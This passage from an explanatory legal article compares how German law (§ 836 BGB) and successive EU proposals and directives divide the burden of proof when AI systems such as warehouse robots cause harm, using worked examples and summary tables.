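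The pedestrian would struggle to meet this standard, because proving a defect would require accident data on the whole fleet, which the producer holds. Wagner therefore considers reversing the burden of proof for product defects, so that the producer would have to prove that the product was sound. This goes further than § 836 and the fowl pest judgment, under which the victim must prove the defect. But if the data showed that the fleet was safe enough, the pedestrian would still lose, even though the robot had made an obvious error.

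### Who controls the risk

Producers do not always have most of the control. According to Zech, automation moves control from drivers to programmers, but an operator who trains a learning system regains some of it. Wagner's premise fits a self-driving taxi with standard software better than a warehouse robot that has learned from its owner's data for two years.

Defenders of presumed fault can point out that exculpation takes differences in control into account. An operator who could only switch the device on and off has little to prove, while one who selected the training data has to explain how they selected it. A rule that always made the producer liable would treat both cases alike, unless the producer could recover money from the operator afterwards.

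The presumption of fault against the operator does not protect the producer. The victim can sue both, and an operator who has paid may have a claim against the producer. The operator is often easier to find, especially if the producer is abroad or the software has several developers. But Buiten and colleagues point out that many firms also contribute to a car, and that the existing rules cope with this. The number of firms alone is therefore a weak argument against producer liability.

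Whether a lack of control excuses the operator also depends on national law. In their introduction to *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*, Gless and Seelmann (2016) report Janal's finding that French law might release an operator who could not control an autonomous robot more readily than the law of neighbouring countries. French law has long made people liable for things in their keeping. If that liability depends on control, an operator can use the robot's autonomy as a defence.

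### A thousand accidents

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI systems cause 1,000 harms of equal size. The operator was careless in 300 cases and careful in 700. Victims of careless operators can prove the carelessness in one case in five. Under a presumption of fault, no careless operator can rebut the presumption, but one careful operator in ten also fails to rebut it, for instance because a log is missing.

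| Rule | Compensated victims of careless operators | Compensated victims of careful operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault liability | 60 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 60 |
| Presumed-fault liability | 300 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 370 |
| Strict liability | 300 of 300 | 700 of 700 | 1,000 |

Anyone who believes that only careless people should pay will prefer presumed fault. Ordinary fault liability produces the wrong result in 240 cases, where victims of carelessness get nothing. Presumed fault does so in 70 cases, where careful operators have to pay. Presumed fault remains more accurate as long as fewer than about a third of careful operators fail to prove their care. Someone who thinks that operators should bear every loss their systems cause will object that 630 victims still get nothing under presumed fault.

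Presumed fault also gives operators a stronger reason to be careful than ordinary fault liability does. If each harm costs €10,000, a careless operator might pay an average of €2,000 per harm under ordinary fault liability, while a careful one pays nothing. Under presumed fault, the careless operator pays €10,000 and the careful one an average of €1,000, so the difference grows from €2,000 to €9,000. Under strict liability both pay €10,000 per harm, but the careful operator pays less in total because it causes fewer harms.

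The result for presumed fault depends heavily on how easily operators can rebut the presumption. If the courts accepted a standard certificate as proof of care, all the careful operators and perhaps two thirds of the careless ones would escape liability, and only 100 victims would receive anything. If the courts were so strict that half of the careful operators failed, 650 victims would receive compensation. Zech's 2016 prediction that operators would usually succeed suggests the first result, while the case law on buildings suggests the second. Whether a legislature should adopt a presumption of fault therefore depends on the standard of care that comes with it.

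The figures hold the number of accidents fixed at 1,000, although the rules differ partly in how many accidents they prevent. They leave out the cost of lawsuits, differences in the size of losses, caps on damages, insurance and bankrupt defendants. They are also based on the assumptions that every victim can show which system caused the harm and that no proof of a defect is required, although a rule copied from § 836 would require it.

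### Proof of fault, defect and causation

The defect requirement can undo most of the gain. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 harms come from a defect and that victims can prove this in 100 of those cases. If carelessness is as common in these cases as in the others, a rule copied from § 836 compensates 37 people: 30 victims of careless operators and 7 victims of careful operators who cannot prove their care. Ordinary fault liability compensates 60. Victims could use either rule, so the two together would compensate between 67 and 97 people, far fewer than the 370 in the table. In practice, carelessness and defects often go together, for instance when an operator skips updates, so the building rule would probably compensate somewhat more people than this.

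Under the same assumptions, product liability compensates 100 victims if they have to prove the defect. Under Wagner's option, producers have to disprove it. If they fail to do so for one sound product in ten, product liability compensates all 400 victims of a defect and 60 others, or 460 in total. When the main obstacle is proving a defect, reversing the burden of proof on that point helps victims more than presuming that the operator was careless.

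Neither reform helps if nobody can identify a system responsible for the harm. Identifying only one of the systems involved can also be a problem. Self-driving cars, for example, may rely on data from other cars and from a shared platform. After a crash, the victim can identify the car that hit them, but perhaps not the source of the false data it relied on. Strict liability for that car's operator would compensate the victim, but according to Zech it could also create the wrong incentives, because the supplier of the data would escape liability and have no reason to be more careful.

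His three steps deal with these obstacles in turn. In the short term, the courts should adapt safety duties and burdens of proof to the new risks, which makes fault easier to prove. In the medium term, the legislature should consider strict liability for certain clearly defined systems, which would make fault irrelevant. According to Gless and Seelmann's summary of his chapter, in 2016 he still saw no need for new strict liability beyond self-driving vehicles. In the long term, if people can no longer avoid digital systems in daily life, Germany could discuss an accident insurance scheme for AI.

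The model for the last step is Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. Victims would only have to show that an insured type of system was an essential cause of their injury. They would not have to identify the particular system or who was responsible. Producers and professional operators would pay the contributions. Janal also considered a common insurance pool.

If everyone simply paid into a common fund, nobody would have much reason to prevent accidents. Zech would set higher contributions for riskier systems and for firms that had behaved badly, and let the insurer recover money from those who had breached their duties. To recover it, the insurer would have to prove who had caused the harm and how, which the victim could not do. But the insurer would have its own experts and data from many accidents, so it would be at less of a disadvantage against a producer.

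## Reversed burdens of proof in European AI liability proposals

While German scholars debated analogies, EU institutions worked on the same problem of proof. An expert group reported in 2019, the European Parliament drafted a regulation in 2020, and the European Commission proposed a directive in 2022. Neither proposal became law. The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, but it is aimed at producers rather than operators.

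Under § 836, the victim must prove the defect and the harm it caused, and the possessor must prove that it took due care. The European texts divide the burden of proof differently. To see how, suppose again that a learning robot injures a lorry driver in a logistics firm's warehouse, but this time the firm may have missed a safety update and the robot's logs are incomplete.

### The Expert Group's report of 2019

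The earliest text is *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose independent members the Commission had appointed. The group kept the ordinary rule that victims must prove what caused their harm, but listed situations in which a court should depart from it.

Under the recommendation on fault, the victim would first have to prove that the technology caused the harm. The burden of proving fault would then shift to the defendant if establishing the standard of care and proving a breach would be disproportionately difficult or costly. The driver would have to show that the robot hit him and persuade the court that an outsider cannot reasonably find out how a careful firm runs such robots. The firm would then have to prove that it took care. The recommendation is more generous to the driver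 than § 836 because he would not need to prove a defect. But the possessor of a house bears the burden in every case, whereas the firm would bear it only if the court found the difficulty great enough. In this respect the recommendation is closer to Mayrhofer's case-by-case reversal than to § 836.

The experts proposed a similar test for defects in claims against producers. They were more cautious about causation, where a court could ease the victim's burden after weighing factors such as how likely it is that the technology contributed to the harm, whether it had a known defect and how well anyone can reconstruct its processes afterwards.

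Two further recommendations would help the driver more. If the firm had broken a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, including a cybersecurity rule, the court could reverse the burden of proving causation, fault or a defect. If logs were missing, or the firm refused reasonable access to them, the court would presume whatever the victim should have been able to prove with them. A missing robot log could therefore spare the victim from proving a defect, whereas losing a roofer's invoice only makes it harder for the possessor of a house to prove care. If the logs were missing because the producer had not built in a recording function, the operator could recover the damages it paid from the producer.

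The experts also favoured strict liability for some technologies, such as those that operate in public spaces and can typically cause significant harm. Where a machine does the work of a human assistant, they wanted the operator to be liable as an employer would be. In Germany, the corresponding rule is § 831 BGB, which covers employees, rather than § 836, which covers buildings.

### Parliament's draft regulation of 2020

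In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation and supplied a complete draft. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution did not bind the Commission, which chose a different approach two years later.

The draft applied to frontend and backend operators. A frontend operator, like the logistics firm, has some control over the risk of using the system and benefits from its use. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, as a cloud provider might. Sections 836 to 838 also extend liability beyond the possessor of the land to others who control or maintain a building.

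The draft would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, even if they proved they had taken care, unless force majeure caused the harm. *Regulating high-risk AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists harm to life, health and property among the losses covered. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property, and it required insurance.

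For all other systems, Article 8 of the draft provided for fault liability with a reversed burden of proof. The driver would have to prove that the robot's activity caused his injury. To avoid liability, the firm would have to prove either that the robot had been switched on without its knowledge although it had taken all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent this, or that it had chosen a suitable system for the task, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. The firm could not defend itself by arguing that the robot had acted autonomously, but force majeure would again excuse it.

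This proposal is the nearest European counterpart to § 836 on the question of care. It applies to the person who controls the source of danger and presumes that person's fault unless they prove due care. The duty to install updates is similar to a building possessor's duty to maintain a roof.

Article 8 is closer to the German rule on working animals than to § 836, because the victim need not prove that the system was defective. If an irrigation hub floods the garden next door because of learned behaviour, the neighbour's claim might fail under a rule copied from § 836 for lack of a defect. Under Article 8, the neighbour would only have to prove that the hub caused the flood, and the owner would then have to prove that she had been diligent.

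Parts of Article 8 were also harsher on the defendant than the building rule. A possessor can avoid liability by showing that the building would have collapsed even with proper care. Article 8 required the operator to have performed every listed action, so on a literal reading a firm that had skipped one irrelevant update could not rely on its diligence. If a hacker who was unknown or had no money had interfered with the system, the operator would have had to pay even if it had done nothing wrong.

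Article 8 reversed the burden of proof as § 836 does, but under the draft's recitals, its explanatory introduction, operators might have found that burden much easier to discharge. Courts were to presume that an operator had chosen the system carefully if it was certified, and had maintained it carefully if the operator had installed all the producer's updates. Regularly monitoring the system and reporting irregularities to the manufacturer would have created a similar presumption. An operator with a certificate and an update history would therefore have had an easy defence, whereas German courts ask more of a building's possessor, as in the crane case.

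### The AI Liability Directive of 2022

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (COM(2022) 496) would have created no new liability. It would have helped claimants with evidence where national law already made someone liable for fault. The European Parliament's official summary describes this help as "very targeted and proportionate". The Commission decided against fully reversing the burden of proof because it feared that the higher liability risk would hamper innovation.

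Article 3 dealt with evidence and applied only to high-risk systems, as defined in the EU's AI Act. If the warehouse robot were one, the driver would first ask the firm or the producer for the relevant records. If they refused, he could ask a court to order disclosure, but he would need enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The court could order only necessary and proportionate disclosure and would have to consider trade secrets.

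If the firm then disobeyed the order in the lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The firm could rebut this presumption, according to the text on EU Monitor. *New EU liability rules on AI* (McCormick, 2022), a barrister's note for clients, described the presumption as a strong incentive to comply.

Article 4 dealt with causation. A court would presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the system did, or failed to do, on three conditions:

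1. The claimant has proved the defendant's fault, or the court has presumed it under Article 3. The fault must consist in the breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that this fault influenced the system's output.
3. The claimant has proved that the output, or the failure to produce one, caused the damage.

If the driver proved that the firm had ignored a required update and that the robot's movement broke his arm, he would not have to prove how the missing update led to that movement. The firm could still rebut the presumption of causation, for instance by showing that the robot would have moved the same way with the update.

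This part of the proposal overlaps with § 836, which likewise presumes that the possessor's carelessness led to the collapse. But under § 836 the court also presumes the carelessness itself once the victim has proved a defect, whereas the directive would normally have required the claimant to prove it. Neither rule presumes that the robot's movement, or the falling tile, caused the injury.

Suppose the firm says that it installed the update, but a fire has destroyed its maintenance records and nobody can establish whether it did. Under a rule copied from § 836, the firm would lose if the driver had proved a defect that contributed to the accident. Under the directive, the firm would probably have won. It could not disclose records it no longer had, so it would not have disobeyed a disclosure order, and without a presumed or proven breach, Article 4 would not have applied. The directive would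 therefore have helped victims much less when defendants had no records to disclose than when they hid evidence.

Article 4 had other limits. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. It applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions although they were required and able to do so. The presumption would probably have posed little risk to the owner of the irrigation hub.

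The directive would have let member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants, so it would not have displaced § 836 or the presumptions for employees and working animals. Germany could also have introduced a presumption of fault against AI operators.

### How the proposal fitted German law

German law already had partial substitutes for both articles. If a party deliberately destroys or withholds evidence, a court can hold this against them. Under § 823(2), someone who breaks a statute meant to protect others is liable for the resulting harm, and courts generally expect them to show why they were not at fault. Prima facie evidence can establish the causal link in typical accidents, so Article 4 would have added most where a system's behaviour follows no typical course.

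The disclosure rules were a bigger change, because parties in German civil cases usually have to find their own evidence, although courts can order a party to produce particular documents. Business groups later objected to similar rules when Germany revised its product liability law. In an opinion included in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut* (2026), the chambers of industry and commerce (DIHK) criticised the bill's sections on disclosure and called for procedural fairness.

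In a 2023 article, Hacker, who supports the analogy with employees, criticised the Commission's approach as half-hearted. Under its proposals, AI liability would have rested mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He wanted one fully harmonised regulation instead of separate directives on fault and on products. Both he and the DIHK criticised the design of the European rules, not their relationship to § 836. German writers discuss § 836 mainly when debating what courts may do under the existing code.

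### Withdrawal of the proposal

In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because no agreement was foreseeable. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. It completed the withdrawal later that year.

In July 2025, after the withdrawal, the Italian lawyer Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk systems in a study for the European Parliament, with a single operator whom victims could sue. His proposal resembles the upper tier of Parliament's 2020 draft more than § 836, because an operator could not avoid liability by proving that it had taken care.

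### The new product liability law

Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, including AI systems. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But a court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage suffered.
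- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. In especially complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulties of proof despite disclosure need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

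The directive eases the part of the lorry driver's proof that § 836 leaves to the victim. If the robot suddenly swung its arm at a person standing in a marked safe zone, the driver could argue that this was an obvious malfunction. The producer would then have to prove that the robot was not defective. This is a conditional version of the reversal that Wagner considered for product defects. A subtler failure, such as a slightly wrong estimate of distance, might not count as obvious. The driver would then have to show a breach of safety rules or rely on the provision for complex cases.

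Under the directive, producers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from their updates, or from the lack of updates needed for safety, as long as these are within their control. They can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, although member states may remove this defence under certain conditions.

Germany left transposition late. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), went to the Bundesrat in December 2025. The Bundestag scheduled the final vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the act that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Nicolas, in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), calls the act the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989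 and expects that the courts will have to clarify when a software error leads to compensation.

The new rules apply to products marketed or put into service from 9 December 2026. The directive's original German text excluded that day, but *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026) corrected the wording to "after 8 December". Older products remain under the old law. If the warehouse robot came onto the market in 2024, the driver cannot use the new presumptions against its producer.

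### Claims against operators that remain under the BGB

An operator does not become liable under the new act merely by using a defective system. It can count as a manufacturer, however, if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Extensive retraining of the warehouse robots might count as such a modification.

The driver therefore usually has to bring his claim against the logistics firm under § 823 and prove that the firm was careless. He may be able to rely on § 831 if an employee set up the robot wrongly, or on § 836 if an automated storage rack fixed to the floor collapses on him.

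German contract law already presumes fault against some AI operators. Under § 280 BGB, a customer who proves that the operator breached the contract does not have to prove fault, because the operator must show that it was not responsible for the breach. A stranger injured by the same system cannot normally rely on this presumption.

The BGB also remains important for losses outside the new act. The directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so if the robot also wrecked the lorry, the haulage company that owned it would have to sue under § 823.

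| Regime | Defendant | What the victim must prove | What the court presumes | How the defendant can rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 836 BGB | Possessor of the land | A defect and the harm it caused | Carelessness and its causal role | Proof of due care, or that the harm would have occurred anyway |
| Expert Group 2019, fault | Person liable for fault, such as an operator | The technology caused the harm, and proving fault is disproportionately difficult or costly | Fault | Proof of due care |
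| Expert Group 2019, missing logs | Operator or producer | Logs are missing or the victim lacks reasonable access | The fact the logs should have proved | Proof of the opposite |
| Parliament's draft 2020, high-risk systems | Operator | The system caused the harm | Nothing; liability is strict | Not possible, though force majeure excuses the operator |
| Parliament's draft 2020, other systems | Operator | The system caused the harm | Fault | Proof of diligence, or of activation without the operator's knowledge despite precautions |
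| AI Liability Directive, Article 3 (withdrawn) | Producer or operator of a high-risk system | A plausible claim; the defendant then disobeys a disclosure order | Breach of the duty of care | Proof that it complied with the duty |
| AI Liability Directive, Article 4 (withdrawn) | Producer or operator | Fault, its likely influence on the output, and harm from the output | The causal link between fault and output | Proof that the fault did not cause the output |
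| Product Liability Directive 2024 | Mainly the producer | The damage, and facts that trigger a presumption, such as an obvious malfunction | A defect, the causal link or both | Proof that there was no defect or that it did not cause the damage |
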